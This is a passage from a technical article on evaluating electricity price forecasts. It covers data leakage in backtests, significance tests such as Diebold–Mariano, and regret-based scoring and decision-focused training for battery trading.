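Many researchers make mistakes on the last row. Genov and colleagues point out that several price-forecasting studies use the grid operators' wind and solar forecasts as inputs, although these can appear six hours after the auction closes. The French operator publishes at 4:15pm and the German ones at 6pm, while forecasts for Belgium and the Netherlands are available before noon. Ben Amor and Ziel (2025), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting*, use these late forecasts in an otherwise careful German test. A trader could have bought a commercial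 wind forecast before noon that might have been almost as good, so their errors may be close to what a bidder could achieve, but their test cannot show whether they are.

*Simulation-based Forecasting for Intraday Power Markets* (2022) reports revisions to German wind forecasts of up to 9.5 GW down and 11.4 GW up between the day-ahead and intraday versions. Those are the extremes, over a longer interval than noon to 6pm. Still, in the invented auction of the first section, losing 7 GW of wind more than doubled the price.

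Past prices used as inputs must also be available when the forecaster has to decide. *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026), a study of an Indian market, uses real-time prices only from two or more days before the forecast day. The more obvious one-day lag would include prices from the afternoon before the forecast day, which are not yet known at that point.

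### An error of 11% that became 39%

In *When Forecast Accuracy Fails*, Falezza (2026) simulates a battery trading in several German and Swiss markets, mainly to study how well forecasts rank the hours of a day. An early version of the model for German day-ahead prices had a MAPE of 11%. One input was the same-day price of frequency containment reserve, which grid operators pay to batteries and power plants that stand ready to correct small imbalances. Falezza classed this input as look-ahead and removed it, and the MAPE rose to 39%.

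Whether the reserve price leaked depends on when the system makes its forecast. In Falezza's timetable, the reserve auction clears at 8am on the day before delivery and the day-ahead auction at noon. A trader who forecasts tomorrow's prices at 11:30am already knows tomorrow's reserve price and may use it. But Falezza's system also forecasts after the noon auction, to plan the battery's operation over the following days. The reserve auctions for those days have not taken place, so the input was unavailable for that purpose and 39% is the correct figure. The same data can be a legitimate input in one test and leakage in another, so the researcher has to write down the time of the forecast before choosing the inputs.

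An error far below those in comparable studies is the usual warning sign. The researcher can then remove inputs one at a time. If a single input accounts for most of the accuracy, the next step is to find out when it became public. The jump alone proves nothing, because a good legitimate input would cause one too. (Its size is also a rough guide here, since MAPE depends so heavily on hours with prices near zero.)

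Falezza's weather data may have a similar problem because they come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. If a model receives reanalysis data for the hours it is forecasting, it is using the actual weather, which no trader knows in advance. A backtest needs archived weather forecasts instead.

### Forecasts with misleading timestamps

Archived forecasts can also leak future information into the test. Weather services start their models at fixed times, such as 6am UTC, and the results take hours to arrive, but archives usually label each run by its start time. A researcher who asks for the latest run before gate closure may get one that was not yet available at gate closure.

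Alfalah (2026), in *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, measured how often this happens, using 128,656 forecast runs for Great Britain from 2022 to 2026. The British day-ahead auction closes at 9:50am local time. The 6am UTC run of GFS, the American global weather model, typically arrives about 3.6 hours after it starts, at 9:36am UTC. In winter that is 14 minutes before the auction closes. In summer British clocks are an hour ahead of UTC, so the auction closes at 8:50am UTC, 46 minutes before the run arrives. Choosing runs by start time therefore picked an unpublished GFS run on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days. For six of the ten model configurations in the archive, the share was above 99% at one of the two auctions Alfalah examined.

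A fixed allowance for the delay can also go out of date. The 6am run of ICON, the German weather service's model, took 2.68 hours to arrive in late 2021 and 3.20 hours in the second half of 2026. In 2026 the run missed the summer gate almost every day.

Using the wrong run made the forecasts of wind, solar output and demand from 9% less accurate to 24% more accurate, so researchers can't correct a leaky study by adding a standard margin to its errors. They have to choose runs by publication time, setting the gate in local time and allowing a few minutes for placing bids. The archive may still hold different numbers from those that traders saw, because a run keeps changing as its later hours arrive. Alfalah's strictest rule accepts only runs that had stopped changing before the gate, which guarantees that the numbers match what traders saw but excludes some runs they could have used.

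### Revised data and missing data

Output and demand figures are also revised after publication. Alfalah cites work in macroeconomics by Croushore and Stark, who found that forecast errors can look deceptively low with revised data. A model trained on revised figures will receive preliminary ones in daily use and may perform worse for no visible reason. To catch this early, an evaluator can run the model live for a few weeks, save its inputs, and rebuild the inputs for the same weeks from the archive. Any difference between the two sets needs an explanation.

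EnergyBench, the live benchmark that Genov and colleagues run, saves a copy of all inputs at 11:30am each day and gives every model that copy. It ignores forecasts that finish after noon. It freezes measurements of wind, solar output and demand once they are complete, then checks them again for three days. If the day's total energy changes by more than 0.5%, the benchmark rescores that day. Day-ahead prices need no such rule because the auction settles them.

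Inputs also go missing. In September 2026, the public platform of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, lacked 12% of the quarter-hourly values for Belgian wind output. EnergyBench fills such gaps from the national operator's data and records the source of each value. If a weather run is incomplete, EnergyBench retries up to five times, then uses an earlier run.

The strictest rule for a backtest is to score every model on every day and substitute a naive forecast whenever a model produces nothing, because a trader has to bid whether or not the data arrive. Deleting days with gaps is easier, but it can remove the days when markets also failed. It also leaves each model scored on a different set of days, which shows up as unequal counts in the results.

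### Re-estimating the model

Traders keep updating their models with new prices, so a backtest should do the same. Lago and colleagues recommend re-estimating the model every day, or 365 times in a one-year test. They say a model is unlikely to suit these markets if re-estimating it takes more than 30 minutes to an hour.

For each of 1,095 test days, Ben Amor and Ziel retrain on the most recent 1,091 days, then move the window forward by one day. Each day's training starts from the previous day's parameters, which saves time. If a researcher estimates a model only once, its error tends to grow relative to that of a regularly updated model as the test goes on. Plotting both errors by month will show this change, which a single average would hide.

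The length of the training window also affects forecast accuracy. In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, Serafin and Nitka (2025) compared versions of the same regression on German, Spanish and New England prices. Among their standard methods, a single window of 728 days was usually the least accurate, and an average of forecasts from six windows between 56 and 728 days was usually the best. Short windows adapt quickly, while long ones give stable estimates. Averaging combines some of both.

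Data preparation can leak later information into earlier forecasts. In Ben Amor and Ziel's data, the standard deviation of German prices rose from €53 before 2022 to €115 in the test period. If a researcher scales all prices by the standard deviation of the full data set, every forecast made before the energy crisis will contain information about it.

### Tuning and pretraining on the test period

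Most models have settings that the researcher chooses, such as the size of a neural network or the length of the window. Lago and colleagues found that in many studies, researchers choose these settings by trying several values on the test data and reporting the best result.

Suppose a researcher tries 100 equally good settings, and chance scatters their measured MAEs independently around the true value with a standard deviation of €0.20. The best of the 100 will look about €0.50 better than it is. This apparent advantage disappears on new data, so testing the setting again there can expose it. To prevent the problem, researchers should choose the settings on an earlier period and keep them fixed during the test, as Ben Amor and Ziel do with the two years before their test begins.

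Some studies pick their test weeks at random from the whole data set, so the model trains on days just before and just after each one. Lago and colleagues say the test set should always be the last part of the data.

With foundation models, the researcher can't fix this problem by splitting the data, because the developer has already trained the model on data sets that may include the test period. The test period of Lago and colleagues' public data for the Nordic market ends in 2018, so most developers could have included it. Genov and colleagues cite evidence of a subtler overlap, in which the training data contain a different series that moves with the test series. For example, a model trained on Dutch prices for 2024 has trained on something close to the German ones. General forecasting benchmarks may have the same problem. The safe solution is to test only on days after the model's release.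 If the model's lead over a conventional model is larger before that date than after it, overlap is one possible reason.

### How long to test, and through which changes

At the time of Lago and colleagues' review, many studies tested forecasts on only four weeks, one from each season. Researchers can choose weeks that favour their method, and even fairly chosen weeks leave out most of the conditions that can occur. Accuracy in a windy winter week is a poor guide to accuracy in a calm one, and rare events, such as several plants closing for maintenance at once, will probably not fall within the four weeks. Lago and colleagues recommend testing on at least a year of data and use two years themselves. They also ask researchers to compare new methods with established ones and to publish their data and code.

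Tests have become longer since then. Ben Amor and Ziel cover three years, from January 2022 to January 2025. Serafin and Nitka cover four, from 2021 to 2024, and report each separately because the market changed so much. The German RMSE of one of their methods shows why:

| Year | RMSE (€/MWh) | Share of four-year squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23.27 | 14% |
| 2022 | 41.88 | 44% |
| 2023 | 22.64 | 13% |
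| 2024 | 34.00 | 29% |

High fuel prices pushed German electricity prices to records in 2022. A model that forecast that year well could have a lower pooled RMSE than a model that was more accurate in the other three years. Separate figures for each year let a user decide how much weight to give the possibility of another crisis.

Growing solar output changes prices more gradually. SMARD reported record German solar generation in every quarter of 2025, and negative prices became more common that year. A model with a long training window learns partly from years with fewer panels, so its price forecasts for sunny middays will tend to be too high. The average signed error by hour of the day shows this bias better than MAE does.

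The switch from hourly to quarter-hourly prices came at a single auction, on 30 September 2025, according to EPEX SPOT's *Successful Implementation of 15-Minute Market Time Unit (MTU) in SDAC* (2025). A model trained only on hourly history can't learn how prices vary within the hour. The switch also distorts averages over all German prices for 2025, because the last three months supply 8,836 of the 15,387 prices, or 57%. Averaging the errors within each day first gives every day the same weight. The code also has to allow for days with 92 or 100 prices when the clocks change.

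### The Diebold–Mariano test

Even a well-run test covers a limited number of days, and one model may lead by luck. The standard check is the Diebold–Mariano test, which looks at the difference between two models' losses. Here it is on eight invented days, with each model's MAE for the day in €/MWh:

| Day | Model A | Model B | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
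| 3 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Average | 11.5 | 10.5 | **1.0** |

The average difference $\hat{\mu}$ is €1 in favour of B, and the standard deviation of the differences, $\hat{\sigma}$, is €1.50. With $N$ days, the test statistic is

$$\text{DM} = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{\hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}} = \sqrt{8} \times \frac{1}{1.5} \approx 1.89$$

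If the two models were equally accurate in the long run, this statistic would fall outside ±1.96 in about 5% of long tests, so 1.89 just misses significance at the 5% level. Eight days are too few for that threshold to be reliable, but the same average and spread over 32 days would give 3.77, which is strong evidence that the models differ in accuracy.

If the evaluator had planned beforehand to test only whether B is better than A, the threshold would have been 1.64 and B would have passed. Lago and colleagues recommend running this one-sided test in both directions. With each test at the 5% level, an evaluator will declare a winner between two equally good models about 10% of the time.

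The formula treats the days as independent, but a model that does badly on one windless day often does badly on the next. Frederiksen and colleagues give the standard correction, which replaces the variance of the differences with the long-run variance:

$$\sigma^2 = \text{var}(X_0) + 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\text{cov}(X_0, X_t)$$

Here $X_t$ is the difference on day $t$. Suppose the lead averages €0.30 a day over a year, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of €2.50. The simple formula gives a statistic of 2.29, which is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. If each day's difference has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous day's, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.3 for each further day of separation, the long-run variance is 1.86 times the ordinary one. The statistic then drops to 1.68, which is not significant at that level.

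### Twenty-four prices at once

Correlation is even stronger within a day, because the forecaster predicts all of tomorrow's prices from the same information. If the wind forecast is wrong, the price forecasts for most hours will be wrong in the same direction. In the extreme case where the loss difference is identical in all 24 hours, treating the hours as independent makes the test statistic too large by a factor of √24, or nearly five.

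Lago and colleagues suggest two ways round this. The first is to test each hour of the day separately and count the hours in which one model is significantly better. This shows when a model is strong, but at the 5% level about one of 24 hourly tests, or five of 96 quarter-hourly tests, will be significant by chance. The second is to add up each day's absolute errors and run a single test on the daily totals, as in the example above. For squared errors, their version takes the square root of each day's sum, so forecasting the mean no longer minimises the expected loss. A test of MSE should use the daily sums without the root.

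### When the better model depends on the day

Two models can have the same average error but perform better under different conditions. Suppose A's daily error is €1 lower after calm days and B's is €1 lower after volatile days, and both kinds of day are equally common. The Diebold–Mariano test finds no difference between them, but a trader who uses A after calm days and B after volatile days reduces the average daily error by €0.50 compared with using either one throughout.

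The Giacomini–White test looks for such patterns. It regresses the daily difference $\Delta_d$ on information from the day before:

$$\Delta_d = \phi' X_{d-1} + \epsilon_d$$

The vector $X_{d-1}$ contains a constant and, in Lago and colleagues' version, the differences on earlier days. The coefficients $\phi$ measure how well this information predicts which model will do better, and $\epsilon_d$ is what remains. With only the constant, the regression reduces to the Diebold–Mariano test. The conditional test also accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the models. It works even when one model is a simplified version of the other, provided the length of the training window stays fixed during the test.

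### Heavy tails and many models

Heavy tails distort both kinds of test. In simulations by Frederiksen and colleagues, the distortion came mostly from lopsided tails, where one model has most of the extreme losses. With symmetric tails, a Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% level had a false-positive rate between 3% and 8%. With lopsided tails and a tail index of 1.5, the rate was about 18%, and it was still 16% even with 100,000 observations.

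Their remedy, subsampling, recalculates the statistic on many shorter blocks of consecutive observations and takes the significance thresholds from those results. At an index of 1.5 and 1,000 observations, this cut the false-positive rate to 8%, but at an index of 1.1 the rate was still 50%. On forecasts of exchange-rate risk for the Korean won, one model was significantly better than all nine rivals under the ordinary test, but its advantage over three simple rolling-window methods was not significant under subsampling.

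The ordinary test is usable for squared errors on German prices as long as the forecasts stay moderate, but not for Alberta's high prices, which have a much heavier tail. Testing forecasts of extreme quantiles requires more caution in any market. Coelho found that with fewer than 25 expected misses, the ordinary test wrongly favoured the narrower forecast interval more than twice as often as it should. Coelho's alternative, a confidence sequence, suits a live test because it stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results, but it needs two to three times as much data for the same chance of detecting a real difference.

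Comparing many models raises the chance of a false winner. If 20 challengers are exactly as good as a benchmark and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one beats it at the 5% level is 64%. The German study with 392 model variants would produce about 20 such winners if none was a real improvement. Tests of superior predictive ability, developed by Halbert White and Peter Hansen, account for the number of challengers when checking whether the best one beats the benchmark by more than luck would explain.

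When there is no natural benchmark, *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses the model confidence set. This procedure starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the procedure removes the worst model and repeats until the test no longer rejects. It often leaves several models, and in a short test it may leave nearly all of them. Either correction works only if the researcher counts every model they tried, including those left out of the paper.

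## Scoring the decision instead of the forecast

With a Diebold–Mariano test, an evaluator can establish that one model has a lower average error than another. To find out whether a battery owner would also earn more with it, the evaluator has to simulate the owner's decisions:

1. Write down the possible actions, what each one pays and what limits them. A battery owner chooses hours to buy and sell, earns the difference between the prices minus losses and wear, and can't store more than the battery holds.
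2. Fix a rule that turns any forecast into an action. The usual rule is to choose the schedule that would earn the most if the forecast were exactly right.
3. Settle that schedule at the actual prices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a naive forecast.
5. Repeat them with the actual prices as the forecast, which gives the profit under perfect foresight.

Small omissions in the constraints can create profits that no real battery could make. If prices are far enough below zero, a simulated battery can earn money by charging and discharging at the same time, because the market pays it for the energy it wastes. In *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, Mukherjee and Panda (2026) calculate that with their costs this becomes profitable at about −€77 per MWh in Germany, and they forbid it. They also make the battery end each day with the charge it started with, so that it can't sell energy it never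 bought.

The rule also needs to specify which schedule the battery takes when several are equally good. This happened on 39% of days in Mukherjee and Panda's Indian data, mostly because many prices were at the legal cap, so they fix the choice in advance.

Settling at actual prices assumes that the battery is too small to affect them and that its orders always go through, as they would if the owner offered to trade at any price. An owner can instead submit a curve that gives the quantity to trade at each price. *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage* (2025) points out that methods designed to produce a schedule can't be directly applied to such curves.

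### Regret and the capture ratio

Write $\Pi(y, z)$ for the profit of schedule $z$ at prices $y$, and $z(\hat{y})$ for the schedule that the rule picks from forecast $\hat{y}$. Regret is the profit lost compared with perfect foresight, and the capture ratio is the share of that profit the owner actually makes:

$$\text{Regret} = \Pi(y, z(y)) - \Pi(y, z(\hat{y})) \qquad \text{Capture ratio} = \frac{\Pi(y, z(\hat{y}))}{\Pi(y, z(y))}$$

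Regret is never negative, because $z(y)$ is the best schedule at the actual prices. The elementary score of Ehm and colleagues is the regret of a buyer who can only accept or decline a fixed price.

Falezza defines the capture ratio as a number between 0 and 1, but it falls below zero when the battery loses money. It is also unstable on days when even perfect foresight would earn little. Suppose a battery loses €8 on a day when perfect foresight would have made €2, and earns €90 on a day when it would have made €100. The average of the two daily ratios is −155%. Dividing the battery's total profit by the total under perfect foresight gives 82/102, or 80%.

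Even the best possible forecaster has some regret. The battery owner can charge at €60 before an evening with a 5% chance of a €1,000 price. An owner who follows the mean forecast charges and makes €37.50 on average. With perfect foresight, the owner would charge only before a spike and make 5% of €940, or €47, on average. The €9.50 difference is regret from not knowing the future, and no model can remove it. An owner who follows the median forecast of €50 leaves the battery idle and has an average regret of €47.

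Mukherjee and Panda prove that expected regret always splits into a part that no forecast could recover and a part that depends on the forecasting method. A capture ratio of 80% can therefore come from a poor model or a perfect one, so evaluators should look at the differences between models.

### The forecast with the larger error earns more

Suppose a battery can buy one megawatt-hour in one of four hours and sell it in a later one, without losses or costs. The actual prices are €20, €30, €60 and €100, so the best trade is to buy in the first hour and sell in the last, for €80. Here are two forecasts, along with yesterday's prices as the naive forecast:

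| Forecast | Prices (€/MWh) | MAE | RMSE | Trade | Profit | Regret | Capture ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36, 46, 76, 116 | 16 | 16 | Hour 1 to hour 4 | **80** | **0** | **100%** |
| B | 26, 25, 81, 79 | **13.25** | **15.4** | Hour 2 to hour 3 | 30 | 50 | 37.5% |
| Yesterday | 45, 40, 85, 130 | 22.5 | 23.7 | Hour 2 to hour 4 | 70 | 10 | 87.5% |

Forecast A is €16 too high in every hour, which doesn't affect the trade because it raises the forecast buying and selling prices equally. Forecast B is closer on average, but it reverses the order of the two cheap hours and of the two expensive ones. Because it is €21 too high in the third hour and €21 too low in the fourth, the owner sells in the wrong hour. Even copying yesterday's prices, which has the largest error of the three, is worth more than twice as much to the owner as forecast B.

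The trade depends on two features of a forecast: the order of the hours, and the sizes of the spreads between them.

Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, give an example of two forecasts for the same 24 hours. Both have an MAE of €9 and an RMSE of €10, but a battery makes €24.68 per megawatt-hour using one and €0.16 using the other. The errors of the more profitable forecast all have the same sign, so it follows the daily price pattern closely. It picks trading hours further in time from the best hours than the other forecast does, but the prices in those hours are almost as good as in the best ones.

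### Rank correlation and its limit

Rank correlation measures how well a forecast orders the hours. Kendall's version looks at every pair of hours and checks whether the forecast puts the more expensive hour of the pair above the cheaper one:

$$\tau_K = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the forecast prices and the ranks of the actual prices. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski compute it for each day and average the results, and in their tests it tracks battery profits far more closely than MAE does.

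Four hours make six pairs. Forecast A puts all six in the right order, so its Kendall correlation is 1. Yesterday's prices get one pair wrong, which gives 0.67, and forecast B gets two wrong, which gives 0.33. Ranking the three by profit gives the same order.

The match is partly luck, because rank correlation counts all pairs equally. A forecast of €20, €60, €30 and €100 also puts one pair in the wrong order and scores 0.67, the same as yesterday's prices. But the mistake is in the two middle hours, which the battery doesn't use, so the forecast has zero regret.

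A perfect ranking can still lead to the wrong trade. Let the actual prices be €10, €40, €5 and €30, and let the forecast be €10, €40, −€20 and €30. Three of the four forecasts are exact and the ranking is perfect. If the battery can make one trade a day, these are the choices:

| Trade | Forecast profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 to hour 2 | 30 | **30** |
| Hour 3 to hour 4 | **50** | 25 |
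| Hour 1 to hour 4 | 20 | 20 |

The owner picks the trade from the third hour to the fourth and makes €25 instead of €30. The forecast ranks every hour correctly but predicts one spread at twice its actual size, and the owner has to choose between spreads.

Falezza argues that a battery's trading decisions stay the same under any change to the forecast that preserves the order of the prices. This is true if the battery has no losses, no costs and no limit on the number of trades. A battery that can fill up in an hour should then be full whenever the next price is higher and empty whenever it is lower, so its decisions depend only on the order of the prices. In the example, it would make both good trades and earn €55 with either set of prices. But manufacturers' warranties often limit the number of cycles, and Falezza's own simulated battery loses about 10% of the energy in each cycle and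 wears out at a cost of €4 per megawatt-hour.

### Losses and operating costs

Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski assume a battery that keeps 98% of the energy when charging and 97% when discharging, with an operating cost of €11.63 per megawatt-hour in each direction. To store one megawatt-hour, it has to buy 1.02, and it can then sell 0.97. The profit from buying at price $P_b$ and selling at price $P_s$ is

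$$\pi = 0.97\,P_s - \frac{P_b}{0.98} - 2 \times 11.63$$

With these costs, the best trade in the first four-hour example earns €53.33 instead of €80. The trade based on forecast B earns only €4.33, so its capture ratio drops from 37.5% to 8%. Both trades cost €23.26, which uses up most of the smaller spread.

Costs also give the owner the option of doing nothing. If the battery buys at €50, it has to sell above €76.58 to make money. A forecast now has to get the size of the spread right as well as the order of the prices, because overestimating the spread leads to losing trades and underestimating it leads to missed ones.

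A correction that lowers the forecast error can also reduce the profit. Mukherjee and Panda give the example of a market with a price cap of 10, where a trade costs 4 in total and the battery has no losses. The actual prices are 5 and 10, and the forecast is 7 and 14. The forecast spread of 7 is larger than the cost, so the battery owner trades and earns 1. Cutting the forecast of 14 to the cap lowers the mean squared error from 10 to 2, but it also shrinks the forecast spread to 3, so the owner doesn't trade and earns nothing. A correction like this is part of the decision rule, so the evaluator should simulate it too.

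Because a battery loses some energy, the level of prices also affects whether a trade is profitable, though usually not by much. If the battery in the formula buys at €150 instead of €50, it needs a spread of €31.77 instead of €26.58 to break even, since the energy it loses is more expensive. Suppose the actual prices are €50 and €78, and the forecast is €100 too high in both hours. The trade would have earned €1.38, but at the forecast prices it would lose €3.66, so the owner skips it and the €100 error costs €1.38.

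Mukherjee and Panda derive the general rule. If a battery has a round-trip efficiency of $\eta$ and ends the day with the charge it started with, adding $k$ to every price changes the profit of a schedule that charges $T$ megawatt-hours by

$$-k\,(1-\eta)\,T$$

For a battery that is 85% efficient, a forecast that is €100/MWh too high all day has the same effect on the decision as an extra cost of €15 on every megawatt-hour the battery buys. An error of that size in the price differences between hours would cost far more.

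### The procedure on German and Spanish prices

Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, carry out the whole procedure for a battery of one megawatt-hour that can make one trade a day. They simulate it on the German and Spanish day-ahead markets from 2022 to 2024, once without operating costs and once with a cost of €40 per trade, about what energy-intensive industry in Germany paid in grid fees per megawatt-hour in 2024. Their naive strategy always charges at 4am and discharges at 8pm. The forecasts come from a regression that they re-estimate every day. The table gives the perfect-foresight profit over the three years in euros and the share of it that each strategy captures:

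| Strategy | Germany, no cost | Germany, €40 | Spain, no cost | Spain, €40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | €107,280 | €66,055 | €61,477 | €24,694 |
| Fixed hours | 50% | 15% | 11% | −150% |
| Point forecast, trade every day | 90% | 80% | 87% | 40% |
| Point forecast, idle if the forecast profit is negative | 90% | 83% | 88% | 61% |
| Many simulated price curves, idle if a loss is too likely | 91% | 85% | 87% | 67% |

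The option to stay idle makes almost no difference without costs. With a cost of €40 in Spain, it raises the captured share from 40% to 61%, even though the forecasts are the same. Someone who changed the forecasting model and the trading rule at the same time could easily mistake this gain for an improvement in the model.

The capture ratio also depends on how much profit is available. Between the two Spanish columns, the share captured by the point forecast with the idle option falls from 88% to 61%, mostly because the perfect-foresight profit in the denominator shrinks by 60%. Its regret rises by only a quarter, from about €7,600 to €9,500. Publishing regret in euros next to the ratio keeps readers from mistaking a smaller available profit for much worse decisions, just as publishing the naive forecast's MAE prevents a similar mistake with relative errors.

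The last row may overstate what a battery owner could have earned. Weron and Maciejowska let the battery trade only if the probability of a loss is below a threshold, and the table uses the threshold that earned the most over the test years, whereas an owner would have had to choose one beforehand. Their forecasts are also dated 11am but use the grid operators' forecasts of wind and solar output, which in Germany can appear as late as 6pm.

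Their rule for choosing the hours is cautious too. It picks the trade with the highest median profit, which would leave the battery idle on the evening when the price could be either €50 or €1,000. A risk-neutral owner should choose by mean profit.

An owner who does care about risk needs to know more than the total profit. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) also reports the Sharpe ratio, the average daily profit divided by its standard deviation. Managing that risk in advance requires a forecast of how prices in different hours move together. Weron and Maciejowska test one method that forecasts each hour's distribution separately and treats the hours as independent. Its 95% intervals for the battery's profit were too wide, containing the actual profit in 96% to 98% of cases. High prices in one hour usually come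 with high prices in others, so the gap between buying and selling prices varies less than the method assumes.

The choice of naive strategy matters as much here as it does for relative errors. Trading at fixed hours is a weak baseline, especially in Spain, probably because solar power has moved the cheapest hours to the middle of the day. In Mukherjee and Panda's Indian test, a battery scheduled using the previous day's prices captured 94% of the perfect-foresight profit, compared with 96% for the best model.

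### What a retailer and a producer need

A risk-neutral battery owner needs the mean price of each hour. Other users need other summaries, so the same forecasts can rank differently for them.

Suppose a retailer has promised customers electricity at a fixed tariff. For the evening with a 5% chance of a €1,000 price, a supplier offers to sell it electricity in advance at €110. The retailer has to decide what share $h$ of its demand to hedge by buying at that price instead of in the auction. A risk-neutral retailer compares the offer with the mean price, like the buyer with the €80 offer. The mean is €97.50, so it hedges nothing.

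Few retailers can take that approach. Suppose this one goes bankrupt if its cost exceeds €220 per megawatt-hour, and it wants the risk of that to be at most 1%. It then needs the 99% quantile of the price, which is €1,000. To keep $110h + 1{,}000(1-h)$ at or below 220, it has to hedge 88% of its demand, which costs about €11 per megawatt-hour more on average than not hedging. If it accepted a 5% risk, it would need the 95% quantile, which is €50, and would not hedge at all. The mean price affects the average cost of hedging but not how much this retailer must hedge.

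Retailers also don't know exactly how much their customers will use, and demand tends to be high when prices are. Say there is an 80% chance that customers use 100 megawatt-hours at a price of €110 and a 20% chance that they use 130 at a price of €400. Multiplying the mean price of €168 by the mean demand of 106 megawatt-hours gives a bill of €17,808, but the true average bill is €19,200. A retailer that compares a supplier's offer with the mean price, instead of the demand-weighted average of €181, will therefore hedge too little.

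A risk-neutral producer choosing between two markets needs only the mean difference between their prices if its output is certain, and it sells wherever the expected price is higher. A wind farm under dual-price settlement instead needs a quantile of its output, at a level set by the costs of a surplus and of a shortfall. *Feature-driven Improvement of Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading* (Muñoz, Morales and Pineda, 2019) studies the Danish rules, under which only a surplus or only a shortfall costs money in any given hour, depending on whether the balancing price ends up above or below the day-ahead price. The producer doesn't know in advance which it will be, so it has to forecast the average cost of each.

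The quantile rule implicitly assumes that the penalties don't depend on the farm's own output. That is doubtful, because when one wind farm produces more than expected, its neighbours often do too, and the surplus pushes down the balancing price. Muñoz, Morales and Pineda avoid the problem by not forecasting the penalties. They write the offer as a weighted sum of available information, such as the wind forecasts of grid operators in neighbouring areas, and choose the weights that would have led to the lowest penalties in the past.

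### Training a model on the decision

Choosing weights by the money they would have lost is a simple case of decision-focused training, in which a model learns to reduce regret instead of forecast error. This is easy for the wind farm, because the penalty changes smoothly with the size of the offer, but harder for a battery.

Elmachtoub and Grigas train models on regret, which they call the "smart predict, then optimize" (SPO) loss. In their example, a driver must choose the cheaper of two roads. The cost of each road depends nonlinearly on one known variable, but the model can only fit a straight line to each. Ordinary regression produces lines that fit the costs well but cross in the wrong place, so the driver often takes the wrong road. Training on regret produces lines that fit the costs badly but cross in the right place, so the driver always chooses correctly.

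Training algorithms make small changes to the forecast and check whether the loss falls, but small changes usually leave regret the same. Forecast B, for example, predicts €79 for the last hour and €81 for the third. If only the last-hour forecast rises, regret stays at €50 until that forecast passes €81. The battery then switches its selling hour, and regret drops straight to €10.

Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replace regret with a surrogate, SPO+. For a user who maximises profit it is

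$$\text{SPO+} = \Pi^*(2\hat{y} - y) - 2\,\Pi(\hat{y}, z(y)) + \Pi^*(y)$$

Here $\Pi^*$ is the highest possible profit at the prices in brackets, and $\Pi(\hat{y}, z(y))$ is what the best schedule in hindsight would have earned at the forecast prices. SPO+ is never smaller than regret, and it is convex, so it has no false valleys in which training could get stuck. For forecast B it behaves like this:

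| Forecast for the last hour (€) | Regret | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 50 | 56 |
| 80 | 50 | 54 |
| 82 | 10 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 14 |
| 110 | 10 | 12 |

SPO+ falls by €2 for every euro that the forecast rises, until the forecast reaches €101, so its slope gives the algorithm a direction in which to adjust the forecast even where regret is flat. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) describes SPO+ as one of the first and most widely used losses of this kind.

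Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimising SPO+ leads to the same decisions as minimising regret if the distribution of the unknown costs is continuous and symmetric about its mean. Electricity prices with spikes are far from symmetric, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, and whether the method improves battery decisions has to be tested by experiment.

### Reported gains in storage

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Electricity Price Prediction for Energy Storage System Arbitrage*, trained a neural network on six years of prices from PJM, a large market in the eastern United States, using a loss that combines SPO+ with squared error. A simulated battery made $29.86 a day with this network, 47% more than the $20.33 it made when the same network was trained on squared error alone.

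Most of that gain comes from comparison with a weak baseline. The network trained on squared error had nearly twice the percentage error of a random forest (another method that combines decision trees) and of a simpler neural network. The gains over those two were 3% and 6%, respectively, and even these figures are uncertain. A model's profit and regret should add up to the perfect-foresight profit, which is the same for every model, but they add up to about $30.80 for the two versions of the main network, $30.40 for the random forest and $29.70 for the simpler network. If the regret figures are correct, the gains are only about 2%. Sang and colleagues also chose their test days at random, so the models had trained on the days around the test days.

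Mukherjee and Panda ran a stricter test in 2026. They trained five decision-focused models for a four-hour battery in India, tuned them on one year and tested them on the next 1,158 days. The opponents were three ordinary forecasting models and the simple average of their forecasts:

| Forecast | Regret, share of perfect-foresight profit |
|---|---|
| Yesterday's prices | 6.2% |
| Regression | 4.8% |
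| Best decision-focused model | 4.3% |
| Average of three ordinary models | **3.6%** |

The best decision-focused model improved on the regression it started from, but all five were significantly worse than the average. All five were still significantly worse with 13 times as much training, and the best of them was still significantly worse across eight battery designs. The comparison somewhat favours the average, because Mukherjee and Panda had found it in earlier work on the same data. On 53 new days in September and October 2026, when 62% of prices were at the cap, the plain regression had the lowest regret. No decision-focused model beat the average on those days, although most differences from the average could be due to chance.

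The two studies are consistent if decision-focused training mainly compensates for a poor model. A risk-neutral battery owner who knew the true mean prices could not do better with any other forecast. Training on the decision helps when a model can't get all the means right, because it favors errors that do less harm to the decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas found that this advantage grew as the model became less suited to the data. An evaluator should therefore compare a decision-focused model with the best ordinary forecasts available, and with their average, before crediting it with a gain.

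### The drawbacks

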